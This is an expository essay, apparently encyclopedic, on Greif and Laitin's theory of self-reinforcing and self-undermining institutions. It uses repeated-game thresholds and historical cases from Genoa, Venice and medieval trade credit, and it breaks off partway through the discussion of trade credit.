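# Self-undermining institutions and the internal sources of institutional change

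## When an institution sustains itself and when it undermines itself

To social scientists, institutions are arrangements that keep many people behaving in a regular way, such as money, marriage, property law and parliamentary procedure. Some last for centuries and others collapse, often with an obvious outside cause such as a war, an epidemic or an invention. A self-undermining institution instead weakens through its own effects. Over the years, complying with it changes people's wealth, numbers, beliefs or values, until complying may no longer suit them. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) gives this idea a precise form, based on a view of what institutions are and on the mathematics of repeated dealings.

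### Rules or equilibria

The best-known definition of institutions comes from the economic historian Douglass North, who calls them "the rules of the game in a society" in *An introduction to institutions and institutional change* (2012, first published in 1990). These rules may be formal, such as constitutions and contracts, or informal, such as customs and codes of conduct. An analyst who starts from this definition writes down the rules and what each person wants, then works out how people will act.

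In *The Rules of the Game*, Kenneth Shepsle (2016), a political scientist who once took the rules view himself, says it leaves out where the rules come from, why they last, and what happens when somebody disobeys. The last omission is the most awkward, because people disobey all the time. The speed limit on Massachusetts highways is 65 miles an hour, and drivers widely ignore it. Greif and Kingston (2011) point out in *Institutions* that the police sometimes stop a car doing 85 but never one doing 68. A defender of the rules view can reply that everyone is following an informal rule, with a true limit of perhaps 75, but this only renames the behaviour that needed explaining.

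The alternative is to treat institutions as equilibria. An equilibrium (strictly, a Nash equilibrium) is a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone. *The Economic Theory of Social Institutions* (1981), by the economist Andrew Schotter, describes institutions as regularities of behaviour that people tacitly create to solve recurring problems. The political scientist Randall Calvert went further in 1995 and equated institutions with equilibria. On Calvert's account, which Shepsle quotes, it must be rational for nearly everyone to comply nearly always, given that nearly everyone else does.

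Americans drive on the right because they expect other drivers to do the same and want to avoid crashing. A law that told women to drive on the right and men on the left would be clear, but it would fail because nobody who expected others to obey it would want to obey it too. A law that told everyone to drive on the left could work. So the law helps determine which of two stable patterns people follow, and their expectations of other drivers give them the motive to follow it.

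The equilibrium view adds a reason why people comply. This includes enforcers. Police officers and judges are also players in the game, so an explanation that relies on them has to account for why they do their jobs. The same is true of a legislature that enforces its own rules. The US Senate's standing rules provide that they carry over from one Congress to the next, but Shepsle describes how a majority leader could successfully declare otherwise if a majority was willing to go along.

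The rules view does offer an account of change. In a working paper on the same theme, North aims to explain institutional change as endogenous, meaning that its causes lie inside the system. In his account, people form organisations to exploit the opportunities that current rules give them, learn as they go, and then press for different rules. This account doesn't explain why people obeyed the old rules in the meantime. The equilibrium view is also incomplete, because it can show that driving on the left and driving on the right are both stable without showing how a country came to pick one.

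Greif and Laitin define an institution as a system of rules, beliefs, norms and organisations that together produce regular behaviour and that no individual can change alone. They use equilibrium to test whether such a system holds. It is self-enforcing when each participant does best by complying, given that they expect the others to comply.

### A repeated game and its threshold

Driving is an easy case because nobody gains by using the wrong side of the road. But many institutions have to stop people from doing something that would benefit them, and the standard model for this is the prisoner's dilemma. In one example, two traders exchange goods by post, and each can send either the promised goods or an empty box. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one trader.

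| | The other sends the goods | The other sends an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| **You send the goods** | R = 3 (reward) | S = −3 (the sucker's payoff) |
| **You send an empty box** | T = 4 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The order T > R > P > S makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the traders deal only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A trader who cheats gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is honest, and 1 instead of −3 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were honest.

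The traders now trade repeatedly, with no known last round. If both knew which round was the last, they would cheat in it because they would have no future trade to lose. That would remove the reason for honesty in the round before, and so on back to the first. Each trader values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff today. This fraction is near 1 if the trader is patient and low if the trader doubts that there will be another round.

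Suppose both follow a policy of permanent retaliation: send the goods until the other cheats, then cheat forever. A trader who stays honest earns R in every round, which adds up to

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A trader who cheats now gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Honesty is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the condition

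δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount a cheat forgoes in each later round. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. A trader with δ = 1/2 earns 6 by being honest and 5 by cheating. A trader with δ = 1/5 earns 3.75 by being honest and 4.25 by cheating, so they will send the empty box. The threat of retaliation is credible because cheating is the best reply once each trader expects the other to cheat.

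Laboratory evidence partly supports the threshold. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 participants played prisoner's dilemmas for money, most of them with a fixed chance of another round. By their seventh game, 49% of players opened by cooperating where the threshold was met, compared with 14% where it was not. Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible and much more common, but about half the players still opened by cheating.

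One reason is that the formula leaves out S, the payoff from trusting a cheat, because the derivation assumes that each trader is sure the other will start honestly. Real players are not sure, so they also consider what they could lose. In one experiment the chance of another round was 0.75, above the threshold of 0.5, but players who trusted a cheat lost eight times what mutual cooperation gained over mutual cheating. Very few players cooperated. In the traders' case, someone who thinks the other is as likely to be a permanent cheat as a retaliator needs a δ of at least 5/7, more than double the original threshold of one third. Whether an institution holds therefore depends on what people believe about each other as well as on their payoffs and patience.

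### Why change seems to need an outside cause

The same reasoning that explains why honest trade lasts makes it hard to explain how it could stop. If honesty is each trader's best reply to the other's honesty, neither has a reason to start cheating. The political scientists Peter Hall and Rosemary Taylor raised a version of this problem in 1996. Equilibrium theorists explained new institutions as the choice of rational people, but those people presumably started from an equilibrium too, which left it unclear why they would leave it. Greif and Laitin drew the broader conclusion that if everyone is already giving a best response, a change in behaviour must begin with an exogenous shock, one from outside the institution. Endogenous change, which the institution's own effects bring about, then looks like a contradiction in terms.

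Mutual cheating is also an equilibrium of the game, whatever the value of δ, so the traders might switch from honesty to cheating even if the payoffs stayed the same. But something would first have to change their expectations, and nothing in the model does, because every honest round confirms what each trader expected of the other.

*Explaining Institutional Change* (Aydinonat and Ylikoski 2021) argues that the difficulty of explaining institutional change comes largely from what theorists have chosen to explain. Someone who wants to know why money exists at all can leave out the history of any particular currency, treat all its users as alike and assume that they comply. Change then appears only as a jump between long periods of stability, a pattern produced by the theorist's method, whatever the historical record looks like.

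The criticism fits the two traders well. T, R, P, S and δ are parameters, which the analyst treats as fixed from outside. This is convenient, and harmless over a short enough period. But the parameters can change, and years of honest trade might change them by making traders richer, more numerous or less dependent on one another.

### The three "self-" terms

The idea that a social order can ruin itself is much older than game theory. In Plato's *Republic*, love of money destroys oligarchy and love of freedom destroys democracy. The Greek historian Polybius, writing in the second century BC, compared the decay of regimes to rust in iron and woodworm in timber. He argued that kingship turns into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy and democracy into mob rule, each through a fault present from the start. Karl Marx wrote in 1859 that property relations first help production to grow and later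 hold it back, which begins an era of revolution. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that capitalism's success would wear away the social groups and attitudes that protected it. All four located the cause of change inside the order itself, but none stated precisely which condition for compliance was eroding, or how far it had to erode before people behaved differently. Schumpeter came closest on the first point, with a fairly specific list of what capitalism was losing, but he gave no threshold.

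Greif and Laitin call an institution self-enforcing at a given time if complying is everyone's best choice under current conditions. They call it self-reinforcing if, over time, its own effects widen the range of circumstances in which it is self-enforcing, and self-undermining if they narrow that range.

The auction site eBay can illustrate all three. In the late 1990s, its members relied on ratings left by earlier customers when they bought from strangers. A seller who expected buyers to read the ratings did best by sending the goods, so honest dealing was self-enforcing. Each honest sale also improved the seller's record, which gave the seller more to lose by cheating. To that extent, honest dealing was self-reinforcing. But a site where strangers can trust each other attracts more strangers, and reputation alone is less effective at keeping a larger group honest. Greif and Kingston report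 that as the community grew, eBay had to supplement the ratings with formal rules to discourage cheating and settle disputes. They attribute this change to the community's size and do not call it self-undermining. The term applies only to the extent that trust itself attracted the new members. The growth that came from more households going online was an outside shock.

The narrowing can be calculated from the traders' payoffs. Let δ now stand for the weight that a seller puts on future dealings with people who will know how they behaved. Solving the earlier condition for T shows that sellers stay honest as long as the temptation is no greater than (R − δP)/(1 − δ). With R = 3 and P = 1, a δ of 2/3 keeps them honest for any temptation up to 7. Suppose the site grows and δ falls to 1/2, which lowers the limit to 5. The temptation is still 4, so every seller keeps sending the goods, and a buyer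 would notice no difference. Then sellers move into cameras and laptops, and the temptation rises to 6. Sellers would have stayed honest at that level when the site was smaller, but it is above the new limit, so they no longer do.

An institution can reinforce itself, in the sense of becoming able to survive in a wider range of circumstances, even while its benefits to members shrink. Greif and Laitin give the example of state pensions. A successful scheme helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children, so there are fewer workers for each pensioner and the expected return falls. But pensioners also become a larger share of the voters, and political support for the scheme grows.

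Institutional change is much less puzzling once the parameters can vary. Cameras and laptops set off the auction site's collapse, but the same shock would have been harmless a few years earlier. A shock is not always necessary, either. If growth keeps lowering δ, δ eventually falls below one third and cheating becomes worthwhile even at the old temptation of 4, even though each seller has made the best available choice all along. Greif and Laitin call a feature like δ a quasi-parameter because an analyst can treat it as fixed in the short run, although the institution is slowly changing it.

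## The view that institutions erode their own foundations unnoticed

Greif and Laitin, an economist and a political scientist, call a feature of a situation a quasi-parameter if the institution gradually changes it and small changes in it don't change people's behaviour. The first condition excludes the weather, and the second excludes anything people respond to directly, such as prices. Wealth often meets both conditions, and so do people's knowledge, their occupations, where they live and which group they identify with. Greif and Laitin find it hard to think of an institution that doesn't affect such features in the long run.

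If people adjusted at once to every small change in wealth or numbers, institutions would change as gradually as their surroundings and no hidden weakness could build up. The theory therefore has to explain why people carry on as before while their motive for doing so weakens. Part of the explanation is that, with the original payoffs, the two traders can sustain honesty at any δ of one third or more, so δ can fall a long way without giving either of them a reason to cheat. But this doesn't show that they will stay honest, since mutual cheating is an equilibrium too. Greif and Laitin explain the rest by the limits on what people know, what they attend to and what they can agree on.

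### Why people carry on as before

Textbook game theory assumes that players know one another's payoffs and patience, but real traders see only what other people do and know what custom leads them to expect. Greif and Laitin rely on a result by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, which shows that players who know only their own payoffs will learn to predict one another correctly if each begins by giving some probability to what the others will actually do. Custom provides that starting point. It also sums up private information, much as a market price does. Each person complies because complying suits their own circumstances, so general compliance is evidence that it suits nearly everyone.

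This evidence is coarse, though. A partner whose δ has dropped from 0.9 to 0.4 still sends the goods as before, because 0.4 is above the threshold of one third. Other traders can tell that the partner has enough motive to be honest, but not by how small a margin.

Limited attention can also keep people from noticing changes that they could detect if they looked. A settled rule is useful partly because it frees people to think about other things. Those who do notice a change may have reason to keep quiet. A merchant who realises that the old penalties no longer deter anyone gains little by announcing it, and might gain a lot by being the first to cheat.

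The need to coordinate can keep people following an institution even when everyone has noticed that it no longer suits them. Suppose a village holds its market on Saturdays because that once suited the farmers, but everyone would now prefer Thursdays to Saturdays. A farmer who turns up alone on Thursday sells nothing. Somebody has to organise the switch, but each villager would rather leave the job to someone else, and those who would like Wednesdays even better will delay it. Saturday remains what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

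Greif also points to habit in *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* (2006). People follow familiar routines to save mental effort, so they may not reconsider their behaviour even after noticing a change.

Coordination explains why people stay with one equilibrium when others are available, but it can't make them comply once complying is no longer their best choice. People who don't know that this has changed will go on complying, at least for a while. The threshold is therefore the earliest point at which well-informed people would change their behaviour, and the actual change may come much later.

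### How gradual erosion ends in sudden collapse

Two families farm the same valley, and every year each chooses whether to leave the other alone or raid its barns. The yearly payoffs are the same as the traders': R = 3 for peace, P = 1 for mutual raiding, T = 4 for raiding a peaceful neighbour and S = −3 for the victim. Both families have a δ of 0.7, and peace holds as long as δ is at least (T − 3)/(T − 1).

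Peace also fills the barns, so each peaceful year adds 0.5 to T, the gain from a surprise raid, while the yearly income from peace stays at 3. Each year, the families assume T will stay at its current level.

| Years of peace so far | T | Lowest δ at which peace holds | Largest fall in δ that peace survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
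| 6 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.71 | peace has already failed |

For eight years, neither family raids. In the ninth, T reaches 8, the threshold rises past 0.7, and both families attack. The barns grew fuller by the same amount that year as in every other year, but a historian with only a record of raids or incomes would see eight identical years followed by a disaster, and would ask what was special about the ninth. Greif and Laitin expect institutional change in general to look like this, with a crisis revealing that the old behaviour had stopped being an equilibrium.

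The example exaggerates how suddenly raiding starts because it treats both families as equally patient. Aydinonat and Ylikoski criticise this kind of simplification, which treats everyone as alike. In a larger valley with values of δ from 0.5 to 0.8, the least patient families would start to raid once T passed 5, and the most patient would hold out until it passed 11. If T rose by 0.5 a year, the families would start raiding at different times over more than a decade. The early raids might frighten other families into raiding sooner, but this depends on what those families believe about one another.

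The last column of the table shows that erosion also makes the valley, like the auction site, vulnerable to smaller and smaller shocks. Suppose a rumour of war makes both families doubt the future, and δ drops to 0.55. If the rumour arrives when T is 5, the threshold is 0.50 and the peace survives. If it arrives two years later, when T is 6, the threshold is 0.60 and the peace ends. A historian could fairly blame the rumour, since the peace would have lasted longer without it, but the erosion contributed too. An institution can contribute to its own end in this way without ever reaching the point where it would have failed without a shock.

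Reinforcement has the opposite effect, so an institution may survive a shock that would have destroyed it when it was young. Greif calls this hysteresis, meaning that a thing's present state depends on its past as well as on present conditions.

### How much erosion is enough

According to Greif and Laitin, an institution will change from within if its effects constantly undermine the behaviour it produces. It can last indefinitely, they add, only if the range of situations in which it is self-enforcing does not shrink. They call an institution that meets this second condition weakly self-reinforcing.

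Both claims depend on the pace of erosion. Suppose the extra gain from a raid rises by 0.5 in the first year, 0.25 in the second, 0.125 in the third, and keeps halving because the barns are running out of room. T then climbs towards 5 without ever reaching it, and the threshold stays below 0.50. Every peaceful year narrows the range in which peace is self-enforcing, yet with a δ of 0.7 the peace lasts for ever. Greif's formal model excludes such cases by making each step the same size, which he explains as a simplification. The conditions therefore hold for erosion that continues at a steady rate. When erosion tapers off, the outcome depends on whether it stops short of the threshold, which is an empirical question in each case.

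### When people can see the change

What happens at the threshold depends on whether people can observe the quasi-parameter and understand why it matters. If they can't, change has to begin with someone who risks experimenting, or who knows more than the others and acts on it. The others learn from the results. Greif expects this learning to be slow, so an institution may last for some time after its foundations have eroded. Once many people realise that the old behaviour no longer benefits them, they abandon it together.

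If the feature is visible and people understand it, they can act before the threshold is reached. Greif expects this kind of change to be deliberate and usually gradual. People make new rules by collective decision or set up new organisations, often to keep the old behaviour going. If the valley families saw their barns filling, they might hire a watchman. If he cut the proceeds of a raid from 8 to 6, the threshold would fall back to 0.60 and the peace would continue. The valley would look just as peaceful, but by Greif's definition the institution would have changed, because a new organisation would now be helping to sustain the peace. eBay made a similar repair when it added formal rules to its customer ratings.

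Third, people who dislike an institution may pool their resources to bring it down. No single person can do this, since complying is everyone's best choice. But a group can pay people to behave differently until enough have switched that the new behaviour becomes the best choice for everyone else, and the payments can stop.

People who see erosion coming do not always try to stop it. Greif and Laitin point out that the institution's own incentives may discourage them from responding effectively, and that the best-informed people may prefer to say nothing. People who foresee a collapse may even stop cooperating long before it would happen.

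### Greif's formal model

Greif's model of reinforcement is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation changes its own reward. If both players cooperate in round t, each receives b. A player who cheats a cooperator receives b + e, where e is the extra gain from cheating, and the cheated player loses k. If both cheat, both get nothing. In the earlier notation R is b, T is b + e and P is zero, so the condition for cooperation becomes

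δ ≥ e/(b + e).

After each round of mutual cooperation, b changes by a fixed amount ε. If ε is positive, the threshold falls over time and cooperation is self-reinforcing. If ε is negative, the threshold rises and cooperation is self-undermining. The standard repeated game is the special case in which ε is zero.

With b = 10, e = 5 and δ = 0.6, the threshold starts at 5/15, or 0.33. If b falls by 1 a round, it reaches 4 after six rounds and the threshold is 0.56, so the players still cooperate. After one more round b is 3, the threshold is 0.63 and they cheat. They stop cooperating even though cooperation is still worth 3 a round to each of them and mutual cheating is worth nothing. If b instead rises by 1 a round, the threshold falls to 0.20 after ten rounds. A drop in δ to 0.3 would have ended cooperation at the start, but after those ten rounds the players would still cooperate.

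In both the valley and this model, the institution fails because cheating brings in more than the future rewards it forfeits. In the valley this happened because the temptation to cheat grew while the reward stayed the same. In this model the extra gain from cheating is constant, but the reward shrinks.

The model makes the strong assumption that players, who observe b in every round, always expect it to stay at its current level, even after watching it fall seven times in a row. This is easier to accept for something people can barely see, such as other people's patience, than for their own income. If the players understand the process, a positive ε makes cooperation easier still, because they count on future gains as well as present ones. Greif defends the assumption by comparing it with dynamic game theory, in which players take account of how the game itself will change. He considers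 the information and calculation this requires unrealistic as a basis for a general theory.

### First stronger, then weaker

Greif suggests that many institutions have a life cycle, first strengthening themselves and later weakening themselves. One reason for the early strengthening is that new institutions have to overcome doubt. In the valley's first year, each family may wonder whether its neighbour will keep the peace and retaliate only if attacked, or will raid every year regardless. Against the first kind of neighbour, keeping the peace earns a total of 10 over time and raiding earns 6.33, so peace is better by 3.67. Against the second kind, keeping the peace loses 4 in the first year, because the family gets −3 instead of 1. Keeping the peace is therefore the better first move only if each family thinks there is at least a 52% chance that its neighbour is the first kind. After one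 peaceful year the doubt is gone, because a neighbour who always raids would have attacked.

People also come to think of the usual behaviour as fair and to feel ashamed of departing from it. They acquire skills and set up organisations that are useful only while the institution lasts. Those who profit from the institution gain the money and influence to protect it by law.

Institutions may later begin to erode their own foundations. Greif admits that no general theory identifies which kinds do so, but he describes how it happens in those that depend on reputation. People in such institutions behave well because they fear losing future rewards. If good behaviour makes those rewards less valuable, it weakens the motive to behave well. Greif finds, for example, that growth in the number of medieval merchants left rulers with less to lose by robbing any one of them.

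A village lender is a simpler case. Each spring a farmer borrows seed, and a farmer who repays gets 3 a year. One who defaults gets 4 that year and P in every later year, because the lender refuses any more credit. Repaying is therefore better only if δ is at least 1/(4 − P). At first the farmer has no savings and P is 1, so with a δ of 0.7 the farmer repays. But years of good harvests on borrowed seed let the farmer save, and savings raise P. Once P passes 2.57, the threshold rises above 0.7 and the farmer defaults. The farmer is still better off with credit than without it, but the savings that credit made possible have made losing it too small a penalty to prevent default.

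The early doubts can also return later. Suppose a misunderstanding interrupts the valley's peace in its eighth year, when T is 7.5, and the families again wonder what kind of neighbour they have. Peace now yields only 0.17 more than raiding against a peaceful neighbour, and still yields 4 less against a permanent raider. Each family would have to be 96% sure that the other was peaceful before resuming the peace. An old peace that would have lasted if undisturbed may therefore be almost impossible to restart.

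Institutions need not follow this life cycle. The lender could offer richer farmers larger loans, which would raise the value of staying in good standing. Greif's argument also does not imply a set length for either phase.

### Why shrinking benefits need not mean shrinking support

Greif and Laitin use their pension example partly to argue against treating shrinking benefits as the test of whether an institution is weakening. They find this test in the work of the political scientist Paul Pierson. In 1994 Pierson studied why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had so much difficulty cutting the welfare state, and found that welfare programmes had built up large groups of people who depended on them. He later explained such durability by increasing returns, meaning that switching to an alternative becomes harder over time. Greif and Laitin accept much of this but object that Pierson doesn't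 specify which condition for a programme's survival is changing.

Suppose workers pay 15% of their wages into a pension scheme that pays out everything it collects. With four workers to each pensioner, the pension is 60% of a wage. With two, it falls to 30%, and pensioners have gone from a fifth of the adult population to a third. If the scheme survives as long as most voters want to keep it, the smaller pension matters less than the growing number of people who live on it. Workers close to retirement may well vote with the pensioners, because they have paid in for decades and would get nothing back if the scheme closed.

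The valley is the reverse case, since the benefits of peace never fell before the peace collapsed. In each example, the condition that keeps people complying matters more than the level of benefits, which is a poor guide to it.

The pension result depends on votes being what keeps a scheme in place, but a scheme also needs people to pay for it. If young workers can emigrate or work off the books, the falling return gives them a reason to do so, and the scheme could lose its contributors even while most voters still support it.

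### Does the theory explain anything by itself?

Aydinonat and Ylikoski call the idea of a quasi-parameter ingenious. They credit it with separating the existence of an equilibrium from the stability of an institution over time, which equilibrium theorists tend to conflate. They also like that the same kind of process can explain both persistence and change. But they object that quasi-parameters are only placeholders for whatever side effects turn out to matter. The model doesn't specify in advance which features belong in that category, so the analyst has to choose them case by case, after studying the history. Aydinonat and Ylikoski think one could drop the formal models from Greif and Laitin's historical studies and lose very little, because the explanation comes from the historical details.

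*Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* raises the related objection that Greif's definition makes institutions change constantly, because it counts beliefs and organisations as parts of an institution. His definition makes it easier to describe how the parts affect one another, but it is somewhat less clear empirically than North's simpler one.

One of Greif and Laitin's examples supports the critics. As the French state took more control of the economy, it bypassed local business associations, which withered. When a left-wing government in the 1980s wanted to revive small firms through local initiative, it found no organised business partner. Greif and Laitin call this a self-undermining process, with the number of associations as the quasi-parameter, but add that Pierson might describe it as increasing returns to state control. Both descriptions fit, because state control was becoming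 harder to replace while cooperation between government and local business was becoming harder to sustain. The terms don't determine which of these is the institution to be explained.

The best reply is that the analyst can write down the condition for compliance before knowing the outcome. In the valley that condition contains T, R, P and δ, so these are the candidates, and the next step is to ask how years of peace affect each of them. The condition doesn't contain the victim's payoff S, which rules S out, so more painful raids should not affect compliance between families that are sure of each other.

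Greif and Laitin give an example in which the parameter could be chosen before a dictator fell, because an earlier theory had already identified it. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had argued in 2003 that a leader's survival depends on the number of supporters the leader needs divided by the number of people with a say in choosing leaders. When this ratio is low, supporters are easy to replace, so they stay loyal. Greif and Laitin ask what long rule does to this ratio. People outside the leader's coalition have a reason to emigrate, and when they leave, the denominator shrinks, which raises the ratio and weakens loyalty.

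The theory also has implications that a historian could check and that a plain narrative wouldn't suggest. A self-undermining institution should survive a given shock early on but succumb to a similar one later, and a self-reinforcing institution should do the opposite. Greif and Laitin also propose testing an explanation against parts of the society that weren't used to build it. For instance, their account of Venice and Genoa implies that marriages between clans became more common in Venice.

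This reply answers the charge that the choice of quasi-parameters is arbitrary, but much of the objection still holds. Greif and Laitin concede that a "tautological residue" will remain until someone tests such models on cases other than the ones that inspired them. Greif also says that no theory explains how far or how fast reinforcement goes. An analyst can therefore work out in advance which features to watch and which direction of drift is dangerous, but has to learn the speed from history. Without knowing the speed, the analyst can't tell whether an institution has ten years left or three hundred. Greif and Laitin did make one forecast in 2004, about the politics of ethnicity in Estonia.

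## Genoa, Venice, medieval trade and Estonia

Greif and Laitin made their forecasts about Estonia and Nigeria before the outcomes were known. Most of the other evidence for unnoticed erosion comes from medieval cases, whose outcomes analysts know before they choose which features to call quasi-parameters. The best-developed of these cases are the governments of Genoa and Venice and a system of trade credit that spread across much of western Europe.

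### Genoa

Genoa became a self-governing commune around 1096. Consuls from the leading clans ran it, and a clan that controlled the consulate could profit from the city's resources and power. Greif and Laitin explain the early peace by mutual deterrence. Each of the two main clans expected the other to seize the city if it got the chance, but neither tried because the other was strong enough to fight back. Meanwhile, they pooled their resources to expand the city's trade.

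That trade made control of Genoa more valuable. Each clan feared that the other would attack if it ever became weak, so both armed. They bought and fortified land, built networks of dependent clients, and taught their members to avenge insults to the clan's honour.

In 1154 the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, began trying to regain control of northern Italy. The threat gave Genoa's clans more reason to stay at peace with each other, and while it lasted they acquired trading possessions overseas and made long-distance commerce the basis of the city's economy. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew the emperor's attention away, and a long civil war began in Genoa.

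The evidence for erosion comes from comparing Genoa before 1154 with Genoa after 1164. The city faced little outside threat in either period, but it was peaceful in the first and at war with itself in the second. Greif and Laitin infer that the wealth, fortresses and loyalties of the intervening years had made peace harder to sustain. Even if the emperor's departure counts as an outside cause, the comparison holds the level of outside threat roughly constant. But it compares one city with itself, and things other than wealth could have changed in between. The worst fighting also did not come until 1189 to 1194, a generation after the emperor turned away.

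In 1194 a later emperor needed Genoa's navy, so he used promises and threats to push the clans into a new arrangement. The city began hiring a *podestà*, a governor from outside Genoa who served for a year and brought his own soldiers and judges. If one clan attacked, he would side with the other. This threat was credible because the city paid him at the end of his term, and a clan that had captured the city would have no reason to pay him. For the same reason, he had no incentive to help either clan destroy its rival. A committee from the city's neighbourhoods, too large for one clan to dominate, chose each new governor.

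The podestà made attacks less likely to succeed, but he gave the clans no reason to disarm. Suppose each clan has 100 fighters, the podestà has 50, and the larger side always wins. An attacker faces the other clan and the podestà, 150 fighters in total, so it needs to be more than 50% stronger than its rival. If both clans keep recruiting until they have 400 each, an attacker faces 450, and a lead of just over 12.5% is enough. The percentage lead an attacker needs has fallen to a quarter of what it was, even though nobody has broken the peace and the podestà has done his job every year.

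The clans did keep building up their strength, and they absorbed other families through the *albergo*, a formal contract under which several families took one surname, usually that of the strongest. By the fifteenth century about 30 of these groups, each with 5 to 15 lineages, dominated the city. Meanwhile the commoners, or *popolo*, grew rich from overseas trade and became organised through the clans' own patronage networks, until they could upset any bargain among the nobles. In 1339 Genoa adopted a doge of its own, who was a commoner. The podestà system had contained the clans' rivalry for well over a century, though Greif and Laitin describe it as carrying the seeds of its own destruction.

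### Venice

Venice also began with rival clans, which fought for several hundred years over the post of Doge, the city's elected ruler. During the eleventh century Byzantine naval power declined, and the Venetians stood to gain much more from trading together than from fighting each other. They gradually curbed the Doge's powers, and from 1172 he could not act against the advice of his councillors.

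They also made the post very hard to capture. A lottery picked 30 members of the Great Council, the assembly open to all adult nobles, and nine more rounds of lots and nominations followed before a candidate went to the citizens for approval. No committee could include two members of the same family, and nobody could vote on a relative. There were many other offices, with short terms, so most clans could expect to hold some.

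The Venetians divided the profits of government among all the important clans, regardless of strength. If a clan tried to take more by force, it could expect every other clan to join against it, since they all had a share to protect. A clan facing nine equal rivals would need more than nine times the strength of any one of them, compared with one and a half times in the Genoese example. Arming was therefore close to useless in Venice, and Greif and Laitin argue that the clans had little reason to fortify their houses, build patronage networks or teach their members to put the clan before the city.

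Trade made seizing power more valuable in Genoa. In Venice it made every clan's share more valuable, which gave the clans more reason to defend the system. Greif and Laitin attribute these opposite effects to how each city divided the spoils.

Venice's peace may have had causes that predate its voting rules and equal shares. Greif and Laitin suggest that the city's clans probably started out less unequal in wealth and military strength, and that Venice benefited from its inherited office of Doge and a series of able leaders. Any of these could have kept the peace directly and also led to the voting rules and equal shares. They leave open why Genoa did not adopt similar rules. Sharing in Venice was also limited to the nobility, which admitted some new families over the years. Membership of the Great Council became largely hereditary from 1297, and most Venetians were excluded from the arrangement.

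### How biased courts gave fair judgments

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from distant towns regularly gave each other credit, although no state could yet enforce contracts over such distances. If a merchant from Pisa borrowed money in Florence and went home without repaying it, a Florentine court had no power in Pisa, and the Pisan court answered to Pisan merchants. The lender might also know nothing about the borrower's past and never expect to meet him again.

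Greif's explanation, in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, part of his 2006 book, is what he calls the community responsibility system. If a Pisan defaulted on a Florentine lender, the Florentine court held every Pisan merchant liable and could seize the goods of any Pisan in Florence unless Pisa paid compensation. Pisa's court was still biased towards Pisans, but this bias now favoured the lender, because if the court protected one defaulter, all the other Pisan merchants would lose their goods and their trade with Florence.

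Greif gives the condition under which the borrower's town will pay. The value of its future trade with the lender's town, plus the value of any goods at risk of seizure, must be at least

l + i + c + C_L + C_B,

where l is the loan, i the interest, c the lender's cost of complaining, and C_L and C_B the costs to the lender's and the borrower's courts of investigating. If the loan is 100 florins, the interest 10, the complaint 2 and each investigation 4, the total is 120. If 50 Pisans each earn 4 florins a year from trade with Florence, a single lost year would cost Pisa 200. Pisa therefore does better to pay Florence the 116 florins that cover everyone's costs but its own, and then fine the defaulter 120. In Greif's model a borrower gains less than loan plus interest by defaulting, or less than 110 here, so the fine makes default a losing choice.

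This holds even for a merchant on his last journey before retirement, because his town still has future trade to lose. Florence has to be honest as well, so a second condition requires its future lending to be worth more than all the Pisan goods it could seize today.

The system also had to identify people who carried no documents. Merchants from the same town travelled together, lodged together and witnessed each other's contracts. At the larger fairs, they often had their own scribes. A contract written by Pisa's scribe showed that the borrower was from Pisa.

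Two honest courts could still disagree about whether a debt existed. Greif shows that in such cases trade had to stop for a while. If Pisa always paid, Florentines would invent debts, and if Florence never retaliated, Pisans would deny real ones. Because a temporary halt hurt both sides, it discouraged both kinds of lying. Pisa and Florence agreed in 1214 that retaliation would follow if their judges could not settle a dispute. In 1238, after Pisa had refused to pay, a woman named Beatrice obtained the right to retaliate against the city over a debt she said the heirs of Ubaldo Viscount owed her.

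Plenty of other evidence shows that the system existed. In the early 1130s Henry I of England allowed Londoners to recover unpaid debts by taking goods from the debtor's town, village or county. By 1256, towns with about 65% of England's urban population had charters that permitted such seizures. Of the 44 surviving commercial treaties that Florence signed before 1300, 33 mention the practice. Florence had 36 known disputes, seizures or stoppages of trade between 1280 and 1298, involving as many as 25 cities. Even university students suffered from it, and those in Bologna were asking for immunity as early as 1155.

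### What growth did to the system

At first, the growth of trade helped. Suppose a small town's trade with Florence is worth only 100 florins. The town will refuse to pay a claim that costs it 120, unless Florence holds at least 20 florins' worth of its merchants' goods. Once the trade is worth more than 120, the threat to stop it is enough to make the town pay. Greif finds this shift in the documents. Twelfth-century Florentine treaties threatened immediate seizure, but by the early fourteenth century foreign merchants had a month to leave with their goods.

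Further growth made it harder to tell who belonged to a town, because fewer residents knew each other and outsiders knew enough about the place to pretend to come from it. In 1275 the court of the fair at St Ives, in England, held a group of Leicester merchants liable for Thomas Coventry's debt. They protested that he had never belonged to their town. Shortly afterwards Coventry appeared at the fair, said that he was from Leicester, and sued his accusers for damages, who replied that they were Londoners and that the court had no jurisdiction over them.

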